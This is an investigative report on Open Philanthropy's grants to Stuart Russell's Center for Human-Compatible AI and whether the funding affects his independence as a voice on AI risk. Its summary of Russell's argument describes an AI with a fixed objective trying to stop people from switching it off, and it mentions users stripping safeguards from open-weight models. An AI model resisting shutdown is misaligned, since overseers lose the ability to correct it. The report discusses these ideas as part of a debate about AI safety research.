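# Open Philanthropy's grants to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and what they mean for his independence

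## Russell, his center, its main funder and the meaning of "disinterested"

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known academics warning that advanced AI could escape human control. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) there, with a launch grant from funders who already worried about an AI catastrophe and had made preventing one a priority for their giving. The grants are public, so most of the argument over whether he is a disinterested witness to that danger is about how the money affected his judgment, if at all, and how strictly to define "disinterested."

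### Russell and his argument

Russell took a physics degree at Oxford, finished a PhD at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty, according to Porchlight Books' *About Stuart Russell*. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in 1995. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to *Stuart Russell*, a profile from Cambridge's Bennett School. He is a Fellow of the Royal Society and gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. Thirty years of his career came before CHAI, so his standing among computer scientists in 2016 owed nothing to the center's grants, but this doesn't show whether the grants have helped him reach the general public.

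Russell's central argument is about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a person fixes an objective, such as winning a chess game or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. This goes well in a laboratory, where a robot that can only roll down a corridor and greet visitors is unlikely to do anything unexpected. With a far more capable machine acting in the real world, the objective becomes a problem, because nobody can write down everything people care about, with every exception and the right weights. Russell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) that a machine optimizing an incomplete list will therefore be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people want. It will also try to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach its objective when it is off. Russell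 names the problem after King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for.

His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and aim only to find out and act on it. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to accept correction. But he told the technology outlet The Information that perfectly aligned machines are an unattainable goal, and that he regretted having introduced the term for aligning goals in 2014, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026).

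He still makes the case in public. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Bove's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026). In November he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that users could strip the safeguards from freely downloadable models and use them to create biological weapons, as reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

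### The center

CHAI is a research group at Berkeley with affiliates at other universities. Its goal, according to its *About* page, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems", meaning systems whose good behavior researchers can demonstrate. Seven professors from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan joined Russell at the launch. For its tenth annual workshop, in June 2026, the center invited about 250 people to a retreat on the Californian coast. Topics ranged from interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to the ethics and governance of AI.

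The mission assumes there is a problem of control to solve, so the center and its main funder agreed on that premise from the start. Russell (2023) concedes as much in *Progress Report*, where he writes that CHAI relies on gifts from "independent donors who share an interest in achieving its objective". Besides Open Philanthropy, CHAI lists as sponsors the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that funds AI safety research), the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California research center. They did not contribute equally at the start. Conn (2016) wrote in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the Future of Life Institute's own announcement, that Open Philanthropy's grant would be the primary funding.

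### The funder, the foundation and the movement

Open Philanthropy researches causes and recommends grants to wealthy donors. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its staff choose causes based on how many people a problem affects and how deeply, how much further progress more funding could bring, and how little other philanthropists already spend on it. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety, starting in 2015.

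A funder that prefers neglected causes will often become the main source of money for the people it supports, because they have few others.

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to the couple's *Our Story*, they set it up in 2011 and have since given more than $5 billion through it to causes that include malaria, lead poisoning, pandemics and powerful AI systems. The foundation has no employees. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

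Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants to CHAI, Good Ventures awards the money, and the university receives it. The renewal's entry in Good Ventures' portfolio, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, lists Open Philanthropy as the recommender and the University of California, Berkeley, as the recipient. The grants came to about $5.6 million at the launch and about $12 million afterwards. People often write that Open Philanthropy "awarded" the money, as CHAI did in its own notice of the launch grant. This simplification matters little for judging independence. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, Tuna chaired both of the organisation's boards and Moskovitz sat on both, and they hold the same positions under the new name. The recommendation and the payment are legally separate, but they don't amount to two independent opinions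 about whether Russell deserved the money.

The background to these grants is effective altruism, a movement that grew up in the late 2000s around the question of how people with money or talent can do the most measurable good. Its classic answer was mosquito nets, which are cheap and save many lives. Part of the movement later turned to longtermism, the view that threats to humanity's survival are the most pressing problems because the interests of an enormous number of future people are at stake, and AI went near the top of the list. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, a critical account from 2022, counts Moskovitz among the movement's early leaders and describes Open Philanthropy as one of its charitable organisations, with $260 million directed to risks from advanced AI by then. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that President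 Trump's AI czar, David Sacks, had accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. A spokesperson replied that the organisation funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognize.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

Accusations like that one tend to treat "he took the money" as if it meant "the money changed what he says". Medicine has had to distinguish the two for decades because drug companies fund so much medical research. The distinction is central to a 2009 report from the US Institute of Medicine. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. For a researcher, the primary interest is the integrity of the research. Secondary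 interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favors to friends, students or colleagues.

On this definition, a conflict of interest depends on a person's situation, whether or not it has affected their judgment, so finding one doesn't imply bad character. Professionals often object that money would never sway them, or ask critics to look at the work itself. The committee answers that outsiders usually can't determine motives, that people can be influenced without noticing, and that many who rely on an expert can't check the expert's conclusions. The last point applies well to Russell's audience. Someone who hears him on the radio can't easily test his argument about fixed objectives, and asks about his funding partly for that reason.

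The committee also considers some conflicts more severe than others. A conflict is more severe when the secondary interest is larger relative to the person's income or the project's budget, when the relationship is longer and closer, when the person has more freedom in making decisions, and when the possible harm would reach further. It is less severe when colleagues or institutions can hold the person to account.

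CHAI scores high on several of these. Open Philanthropy's grant was the center's main funding at launch. The center's funding came in multi-year commitments, with a renewal, and the committee thinks long-term funding has more potential for influence than a one-time grant. Russell's reach is also wide, since legislators and ministers in several countries have consulted him about AI. But the CHAI grants went to an institution that oversees how they are spent, and the committee worries less about such money than about payments that raise a professional's personal income. Peer reviewers also check Russell's papers, though not his television interviews, which far more people see.

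The comparison with medicine is imperfect. The committee had companies in mind, which need to earn a return for their shareholders and can gain or lose a fortune on one trial. A philanthropic foundation does not sell a product whose sales depend on the research it funds. But it does have a view about which problems matter, and researchers who share that view have a better chance of getting its grants. This pressure is subtler than a drug company's, but a person who needs the next grant could still feel it.

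### Three senses of "disinterested"

In its narrowest sense, "disinterested" means that a person doesn't profit personally from the view he gives. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies before the court fails this test. The grants are paid to the university, which counts in Russell's favor. That doesn't fully settle the matter, because American professors commonly draw part of their summer pay from research grants. Book royalties and fees for speeches or expert testimony would also count as personal profit, whoever paid them.

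In a stricter sense, a person is disinterested only if their institution does not depend on a funder with a stake in the view. Someone can receive no extra personal income and still run a center whose doctoral students and postdocs need the next grant. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* that Russell would not plan to announce such a center without substantial new funding, and that they knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. He had already applied for a large federal grant, so he was also seeking money elsewhere. But he was not disinterested in this sense when CHAI opened, and his defenders don't need to claim that he was.

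In its strictest sense, "disinterested" means having *no prior commitment to a cause*. Russell doesn't qualify in this sense either. He has described AI as both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, according to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, and Conn was already calling him an "increasingly strong advocate" for AI safety in the week CHAI launched. But hardly any expert would meet this standard. An oncologist who has concluded that smoking kills, and campaigns against it, is committed to a cause, and most people would still want to hear from her. Commitment does carry a risk, because someone who has staked a reputation on a claim may be slow to give it up, even with no donor involved.

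The earlier Russell's worries began, the less disinterested he is in the sense of being uncommitted, but the harder it is to argue that Open Philanthropy's money gave him those worries. A critic who cites both his long record of advocacy and the grants has to explain how both can count fully against him.

### Influence, selection and amplification

Money can be connected to an opinion in different ways, and the connections call for different evidence.

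**Influence** means the money changes what the recipient believes or says. For example, a food writer starts eating free at a restaurant and begins to praise dishes she used to dislike. A test for this would compare her reviews before and after the free meals, ideally alongside reviews by colleagues who kept paying. For a professor, the equivalent is to compare his statements and papers before and after the grant, alongside those of similar researchers without such funding. The comparison group matters a lot for AI, because the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed many people's opinions, whoever funded them. A sincere denial is weak evidence either way because, as the committee pointed out, influence can be unconscious.

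**Selection** means that the funder picks people who already hold the view it favors. Suppose the owner of a local newspaper wants lower taxes and hires five columnists who have always argued for them. The columnists are honest and don't change what they write, but readers may mistake their agreement for five independent judgments. The evidence for selection is what recipients said before they were funded, the funder's stated reasons, and who applied and got nothing, which outsiders rarely learn. In Russell's case, the funder's stated reasons are public. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in 2016 that he seemed more focused on reducing AI risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, made the general charge when he told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders "consciously or unconsciously select" for the ideas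 they like.

**Amplification** means that money spreads a person's existing view more widely without changing it, so the public can hear it more often than opposing views. Amplification can be seen in spending records. One small example is the $17,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a publicity firm to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The effect of such spending is harder to show, because journalists had their own reasons to call Russell once chatbots became widespread.

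The three can also combine. Suppose a funder chooses a scientist for a view he already holds, and years of grants then make that view hard for him to abandon. His statements before and after the money would match, which would look like proof of independence. To detect this kind of influence, one would have to watch what he does when evidence contradicts the view, or when his own reasoning leads him to a position his funder would rather he didn't take.

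## The grant records and the reasons the funder gave

Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $17,710,796 to the University of California, Berkeley, for CHAI. It also recommended almost $3 million to a nonprofit that hires staff and buys equipment for the center, and $17,000 to promote Russell's book. Each grant has a public page, so the amounts are easy to check. The reasoning is harder to follow, because staff explained the much larger renewal in a few sentences, though they had explained the launch grant at length.

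### Grants to the university

| Date | Amount | Term | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years | UC Berkeley | Launch of CHAI |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | Two years | UC Berkeley | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five years | UC Berkeley | More research and student training |
| **Total** | **$17,710,796** | | | |

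Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives the launch figures. Open Philanthropy's short pages on the later grants give their purposes, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and renewal entry give the dates.

Published totals disagree because Open Philanthropy raised the amount of the renewal by $600,000 in April 2024, without giving a reason, and older lists have the earlier figure of $11,355,246. For example, *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, puts Open Philanthropy's support at over $17.1 million as of June 2022. The three grants add up to that if you use the earlier figure.

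The renewal more than doubled the funder's average yearly support, from about $1.1 million under the launch grant to about $2.4 million. It came about seven months before the launch grant's five years were up, so CHAI had no gap in funding. The center needed approval for its main funding only twice in its first decade. If fear of losing the next grant ever affected what Russell said in public, it most likely did so shortly before each renewal decision, in 2020 and 2025.

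The five-year renewal ran out around January 2026. Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to the university, as of November 2025, has no CHAI grant later than the 2021 one, and there is no known public record of a renewal since. The support may not have ended, because a decision made in 2026 would be too late for that list, and universities often get permission to spend leftover grant money after the original end date. CHAI was still running in June 2026, when it held its tenth workshop. But a claim that Russell's center still depends on this funder would need newer evidence than the published grants.

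### Money that went through BERI

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a nonprofit that supports university research groups with staff and equipment. Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to BERI for work with CHAI. The university's totals do not include this money.

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Not stated | Contractors and part-time staff for CHAI, and BERI's own core staff |
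| January 2019 | $250,000 | Not stated | Machine learning engineers for CHAI |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | Two years | Machine learning researchers and other support for CHAI |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | Not stated | A computing cluster for CHAI and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Two years | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns |
| **Total** | **$2,985,050** | | |

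The reason for the detour is practical. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI had already done web development and event planning for CHAI, and it could hire engineers or illustrators as needed. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*, the funder concluded eighteen months later, after talking to professors and students, that CHAI could make more progress with more engineers.

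In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 to BERI for CHAI, as well as the $200,000 to the university. The university's grants account for less than a quarter of that month's money. The two largest items on the BERI list, the cluster described by Good Ventures and the November 2019 grant, went mostly on computers and programmers, which machine learning groups tend to run short of.

The direct grants and the BERI money total about $20.7 million. CHAI received slightly less than this, because the 2017 grant also paid for BERI's core staff, who might go on to serve other groups.

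The total should exclude a further $150,000 for BERI, because Open Philanthropy meant it for new collaborations and mentioned CHAI only as an existing partner. In describing that grant, staff called CHAI one of the "longtermist organizations" that BERI works with, whereas CHAI's progress reports describe it as a technical research group within Berkeley's AI lab. Both descriptions could be accurate, but someone who had read only CHAI's would not guess that its funder saw it as longtermist.

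### Grants to other Berkeley groups

Open Philanthropy has supported a lot of work at Berkeley that has nothing to do with Russell, including tuberculosis research, water chlorination and a laboratory for meat substitutes. Its grants to other AI researchers there are easy to count as CHAI's by mistake. The largest sums went to the group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor who works on making machine learning more reliable. He received a three-year grant of $1,111,000 in December 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, and his lab later got $2,587,634 for computing. David Wagner and Dawn Song got $330,000 each for work on systems that resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

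Anca Dragan's case is less clear because she was one of CHAI's original co-investigators. Her own lab, which studies how AI agents can work with people, received $775,000 in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. That money went to her lab, not to the center. The research is harder to separate than the money, since CHAI's list of publications for 2020 and 2021 includes papers that Song and Steinhardt co-wrote. Still, a total for CHAI should leave these grants out, because Russell had no stated role in them.

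### The reasons for the launch grant

Most of the 2016 write-up explains how Open Philanthropy's staff hoped to make AI safety an established field of research. They expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject, discuss it and perhaps build careers on it, and to let people already working on safety spend more time on it. They also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would secure the subject's place in machine learning. They had been studying how philanthropists create new fields, and their impression was that successful efforts very often included funding new academic centers.

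The funder intended its money to increase the number of researchers working on AI safety. A doctoral student who might have spent five years on image recognition could now spend them at CHAI. This is real influence, but on people starting their careers rather than on a professor with thirty years behind him. Russell (2022) reports in *CHAI Progress Report* that six CHAI students finished their PhDs in the 18 months to the end of 2021 and took posts at places including DeepMind, MIT and Oregon State University. Nobody can say how many of them would have worked on safety anyway.

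The center's aims were very close to the funder's. In a 2020 progress report, Russell and his staff wrote that their approach had to become normal in mainstream AI and not stay inside a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", so they sent most of their papers to the most selective general conferences. The similar aims are weak evidence that the funder influenced the center, because any scientist with a new approach wants colleagues to adopt it. A critic could still read them as a sign that the center was carrying out the funder's plan.

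Staff's comments about Russell himself are better evidence, and they point to selection. They wrote that they knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who seemed as focused on AI risks, "particularly the specific risks we are most focused on". Open Philanthropy already had a view about which dangers mattered most, and it valued Russell partly because he shared it. Funders rarely put this in writing. Because Open Philanthropy did, critics who suspect selection here don't need to infer it from a pattern of grants.

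Staff also described him as an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. This hints at amplification, since a funder that wanted only technical results would have little reason to care how well he explains them. But staff may have been thinking of other AI researchers, whom the funder wanted to draw into safety work, rather than the public.

Open Philanthropy's staff had discussed supporting Russell's work with him several times. The two sides began to talk about a center in concrete terms only after Open Philanthropy decided, early in 2016, to make AI risk a major priority for the year. The write-up doesn't mention a competition or outside referees. That is normal for a private foundation, but it means a handful of people could approve the money on their own judgment, whereas a federal agency would have sent the proposal to reviewers with no stake in it.

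The AI safety community may also have influenced the funder. In September 2016 the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led GiveWell and its partnership with Good Ventures, had at first doubted that AI belonged alongside pandemics as a catastrophic threat. The article partly credits the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which also funded Russell, with changing Karnofsky's mind, and presents the CHAI grant as a result. If that's right, the funder adopted a concern that Russell and others were already voicing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the money gave him his opinion. The same article puts Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk at around $7.5 million by then. CHAI's launch grant was almost three-quarters of that, so the funder's early work on AI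 risk depended heavily on Russell, too.

Open Philanthropy's internal grant write-ups typically include staff's reservations and uncertainties as well as the case in favor, according to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a post on the funder's own site. The public CHAI page contains the case in favor and a forecast, but no list of reservations. Berkeley staff reviewed it before publication, as they did the pages for the two later grants. Pages that the grantee has checked are good sources for amounts and dates, but are less likely to reveal the funder's concerns.

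### The forecast and what became of it

Staff attached one prediction to the launch grant, a 50% chance that in two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of the funder's technical advisors. *Internal Forecasts* explains that Open Philanthropy had begun recording such predictions in early 2016 so that it could later check their accuracy.

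The two years from the award ended in August 2018, but Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the CHAI forecast. Prieto says the person who made a prediction normally marks it true or false while investigating a renewal, so someone would probably have scored this one in 2020, before CHAI's grant was renewed. Prieto's post gives only totals for the whole organisation. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false, and another 487 were overdue.

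Even the forecast's individual accuracy score would not show whether the event happened. Open Philanthropy uses the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 50% forecast gets the same score either way, since (0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, so an outsider would need to see whether the forecast was marked true or false.

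The other records allow a guess about whether the forecast came true. The reputation part probably did, since it required only one approving advisor, and the funder is unlikely to have more than doubled its support for a center that none of its advisors respected. The spending part seems doubtful. The launch grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so CHAI would have needed nearly $900,000 a year from elsewhere to reach $2 million, unless it spent the grant faster than planned. Its other known funding at the time falls well short of that. If the spending forecast did fail, that evidently didn't deter the funder.

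The forecast is also evidence about the relationship. A 50% chance of a modest success is a cool assessment for a $5.6 million grant, and staff published it where Russell, his colleagues and his university could read it.

### Russell's other research money

When CHAI opened, Russell had three other sources of funding for himself and his students, according to the 2016 write-up. FLI had given about $340,000, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had given about $280,000. The third source was the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, which had given about $1.5 million over ten years. Staff understood that most of this money was already committed or soon would be.

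Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on what he called humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to the Inside Philanthropy article. Open Philanthropy had funded FLI too, so it is not certain whose money reached Russell's lab. Musk is a more awkward donor than Moskovitz and Tuna in one respect, because Russell later served as a paid expert in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. But the sum is small, about 3% of Musk's gift and about 6% of the CHAI launch grant, and it came through FLI rather than directly from a donor.

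Russell's record with DARPA is a small test of whether his opinions follow his funders. In 2017, a year after the write-up listed DARPA among his funding sources, he created *Slaughterbots*, a short film warning about weapons that choose their own targets, and he has since campaigned for a ban on them. A scientist careful not to annoy the Pentagon would be unlikely to do that. But this is only weak evidence about CHAI, because DARPA's grant was about a twentieth the size of Open Philanthropy's, and losing it wouldn't have closed a center.

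Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for between $7 million and $10 million over ten years, which would have made CHAI much less dependent on a single donor. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, partly because such grants are very competitive. The application probably failed, since the center's later reports describe its main support as gifts from donors, and Russell presented a workshop in October 2022, six years after the launch, as CHAI's first with government funding. His 2020 report also mentions an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, a competitive award for work in the social sciences and humanities, which he planned to use for research on how a machine should act on behalf of many people at once.

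### How much of the budget came from one funder

CHAI's progress reports describe its people, papers and talks in detail but don't include a budget, so any estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of its funding has to come from other figures. The launch is the easiest period to check. Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. At $1.1 million a year, the launch grant would have covered 56% to 74% of that. It would have covered only a sixth of the budget of about $7 million a year that he hoped to reach eventually.

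The EA Forum page lists CHAI's main donors up to June 2022. Open Philanthropy gave $17.1 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000. Both smaller donors support work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy supplied 95% of the listed total. Including the FLI, DARPA and Leverhulme grants from 2016 lowers its share to about 85%, but Russell held those grants in his own name, and they may not all have gone toward CHAI's work.

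Both percentages are rough. They compare what funders had promised, not what CHAI had spent, and in June 2022 more than half of the renewal's term remained. They leave out gifts from individuals and smaller sponsors, the academic-year salaries the university pays its professors, and fellowships that students bring with them, such as one Russell student's from the Hertz Foundation. They also omit the BERI grants, which would raise Open Philanthropy's share slightly. Open Philanthropy seems to have supplied more than four-fifths of the traceable outside money and a somewhat smaller share of CHAI's full running costs.

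This is a high degree of dependence. It is more serious than, say, an 85% share from a donor that others could easily replace, because the next two donors on the list come from the same movement. CHAI calls its donors independent, and they are independent of the center, but they hold similar views on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If Russell had publicly decided that the risk was negligible and Open Philanthropy had withdrawn, he could not have expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to replace the money.

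### The money for the book

*Human Compatible*, Russell's book for general readers about the problem of controlling AI, came out in October 2019. In January 2020, Good Ventures awarded the publicity firm Press Shop $17,000 toward the costs of promoting the book, according to the foundation's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant for the funder, also handled the two CHAI-related grants of November 2019.

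This is direct evidence that Open Philanthropy amplified Russell's argument. The money went to a firm that gets authors into newspapers and onto the radio. Russell had already finished writing the book, so the money can't have changed what it says. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $60,859 contract with Brian Christian, a writer affiliated with CHAI, to promote *The Alignment Problem*, his book on how to make machine learning systems follow human values. In that case, staff said openly that they hoped the book would interest academics and others in AI alignment.

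It is unclear how much the $17,000 achieved. In its 2020 report, CHAI listed *Human Compatible* first among its outputs and gave public awareness as one of its two main goals. It counted reviews or extracts in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Economist* and several British papers, including four appearances in the *Financial Times*, and "best book" awards from four publications. Some of this came before the grant's date, and Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook and had a major publisher, would have had plenty of attention without the grant. The sum is about 0.1% of what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI.

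The CHAI grants themselves probably did more to spread Russell's views. In its reports, the center lists academic outreach and public policy engagement among its primary activities, alongside research, and says it also tries to reach general audiences through publications and the media. The 2020 report has a section on raising public awareness of existential risk from AI. Staff could help with more talks, reports and invitations than a professor could easily handle alone. But no public document shows how the money was divided between research and outreach.

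The book grant is the only grant in these records that could plausibly have benefited Russell personally. Authors usually earn royalties, so paying to promote a book may raise its author's income, even when the money goes to a publicity firm. The grant was small, so any gain would have been slight, and there is no public evidence of what Russell earned from the book or what he did with the earnings. Someone strictly applying the narrow sense of "disinterested" would still want him to disclose any gain.

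### Whether any of the money became salary

The published pages don't show whether Russell drew pay from the CHAI grants. Like most American research universities, Berkeley normally pays professors for nine months of work and lets them add up to three months' summer pay from research funds, so the rules would have allowed it. The stated purposes of the later grants mainly concern students and postdocs. But one aim of the launch grant was to let researchers already working on AI safety "dedicate more of their time to the topic", and paying for a professor's summer is a standard way to do that.

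The pages for the three university grants don't include budgets, which would be needed to settle whether the money paid any of Russell's salary. For the much smaller BERI grant of 2017, Open Philanthropy posted both BERI's proposal and its budget for the work with CHAI. The university publishes what it pays its employees each year, but not the source of each part, so a large figure for Russell could come from his chair, his teaching or any of his grants.

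If Russell did take summer pay from the grants, the arrangement would be ordinary, like that of a colleague with federal money. It would still give him a personal financial interest and weaken the defense that the grants went to the university and not to him. As a public university, Berkeley is subject to California's public records law, so a journalist could ask it which funds have paid his summer salary since 2016.

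## Russell's roles around effective altruism and where the donors' wealth comes from

Russell's connection to people who worry about existential risk goes beyond grants. He was advising one of their research centers by early 2014, more than two years before CHAI opened, and he now leads an association that FLI funds. There is no sign that any of these posts gave him a vote on other people's grants. His donors' connections to AI companies are more awkward, because some of them own shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the company's value now affects how much they can give to AI safety.

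### Russell's posts

Russell has been a grantee, an adviser and an ally of effective altruism, but there is little evidence that he is a member. A grantee takes money from the movement's donors and answers for how he spends it. An adviser lends an organisation his name and opinions, usually without pay. An ally wants the same result as the movement for his own reasons, while a member also accepts its method of ranking causes by how much good a dollar can do.

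| Organisation | Russell's role | Date | Pay | Say over grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Founder and leader | From 2016 | University salary; any summer pay from grants is not public | Directs the center's own spending |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Advisory board | By February 2014 | No known fee | None known |
| FLI | Scientific advisory board, and grantee | By 2015 | No known fee; a grant for his research | None known |
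| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | No known post; wrote with one of its researchers | 2015 | None known | None known |
| BERI | No known post; it supports his center | From 2017 | None known | None known |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | President | From 2024 | Not public | Leads an organisation that receives grants |

Russell advised FLI while receiving a grant from it. This was formally a conflict of interest, since he had a reason to stay on good terms with the people he advised. But his grant was small, and FLI chose the winners of its 2015 research grants through an open competition with outside reviewers, which Open Philanthropy didn't do for CHAI.

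The link to FHI, which studied existential risk until it closed in 2024, is also relevant to the CHAI grants. In 2015 Russell published a list of research priorities for making AI beneficial with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of FLI, and Daniel Dewey, then a research fellow at FHI. Dewey later moved to Open Philanthropy, where he handled the November 2019 grants for CHAI and the grant to promote Russell's book, so he was assessing the work of a former co-author. The National Science Foundation keeps reviewers away from proposals by anyone they have written with in the previous four years. Dewey's case would have been borderline under that rule, but private foundations set their own rules.

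Russell has also spoken to effective altruists as a guest. In 2015 he sat on a panel about AI at EA Global, the movement's main conference, with Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2020 he gave a long interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement. Academics speak to many audiences, so these appearances are weak evidence that he belongs to the movement.

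Russell has said little in public about effective altruism, and there is no known statement in which he calls himself a member. In an answer on FLI's page about him, he wrote that people will eventually build systems more intelligent than themselves and will then have to keep control of them permanently. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Semafor's editor that his organisation's staff had seen AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). This reasoning is typical of effective altruism, in which a small chance of an enormous loss can outrank a likely smaller one. Russell's argument doesn't depend on it, because he expects such machines to arrive and asks how anyone would control them, so someone could agree with him without sharing effective altruism's priorities.

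### The association he leads

Russell has the most responsibility at IASEAI. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* describes it as a Paris nonprofit founded in 2024, with Russell as president and Mark Nitzberg as interim executive director. Nitzberg has also been CHAI's executive director, so the two organisations share their leadership. IASEAI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments on AI. Speakers included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*.

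The association's known funder is the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Two FLI pages, both titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, list grants of $1,850,000 (2025) and $1,950,000 (2026), for a total of $3.8 million. Both grants are for general support, so the association can spend them on whatever it needs, including salaries. Whether its president draws a salary is not public.

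This money has a different origin from CHAI's. Musk paid for FLI's first research grants, but its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Russell's newer organisation therefore doesn't depend on Moskovitz and Tuna, but it does depend on a group that campaigns for the same cause as Russell. Critics who worry more about donors' opinions than their shareholdings will see little improvement.

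### The conversation of February 2014

In 2014, GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, talked to Russell as part of an inquiry into how AI might affect society. Its published summary, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, lists his seat on CSER's advisory board among his titles. Berger, then a senior research analyst, took part for GiveWell. Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student and later the Berkeley professor whose group received Open Philanthropy's money, also took part. The wording is GiveWell's, so the notes are better evidence of which points Russell made than of how strongly he put them.

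He expected powerful AI to have large effects that were probably good on balance, but he saw a very wide range of possible outcomes. He thought that companies would race to improve the technology once it existed, as countries had with nuclear weapons, and that regulation might not keep up. He also thought the case for waiting had been better five or ten years earlier, before progress sped up.

The notes already contain the problem of specifying a machine's objective, which he later built his research program on. Training the machine with rewards doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to define when the machine earns a reward.

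In the late 1990s, Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" that left him with the impression that most AI researchers weren't interested in the long-term effects of their work. Some thought the subject belonged in science fiction, and others took any mention of risk as an attack on the field by people who feared technology. Russell thought they had the tradeoff wrong, since society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe.

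Russell said the subject lacked a technical framework. He suggested bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two, and expected them to need a few years after that to publish a framework and get useful results. DARPA or the National Science Foundation would probably not fund a full program until then. The notes don't show Russell asking GiveWell for money. But he had described a gap of several years that public funders probably wouldn't cover, and Open Philanthropy covered it in 2016.

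Russell also named four people GiveWell should talk to, including Bostrom and Bart Selman of Cornell, who was one of CHAI's professors when it launched. A funder new to a subject has to ask someone who the serious people are, but Russell would later apply for this funder's money. He was therefore shaping its view of the field well before its grants could influence him.

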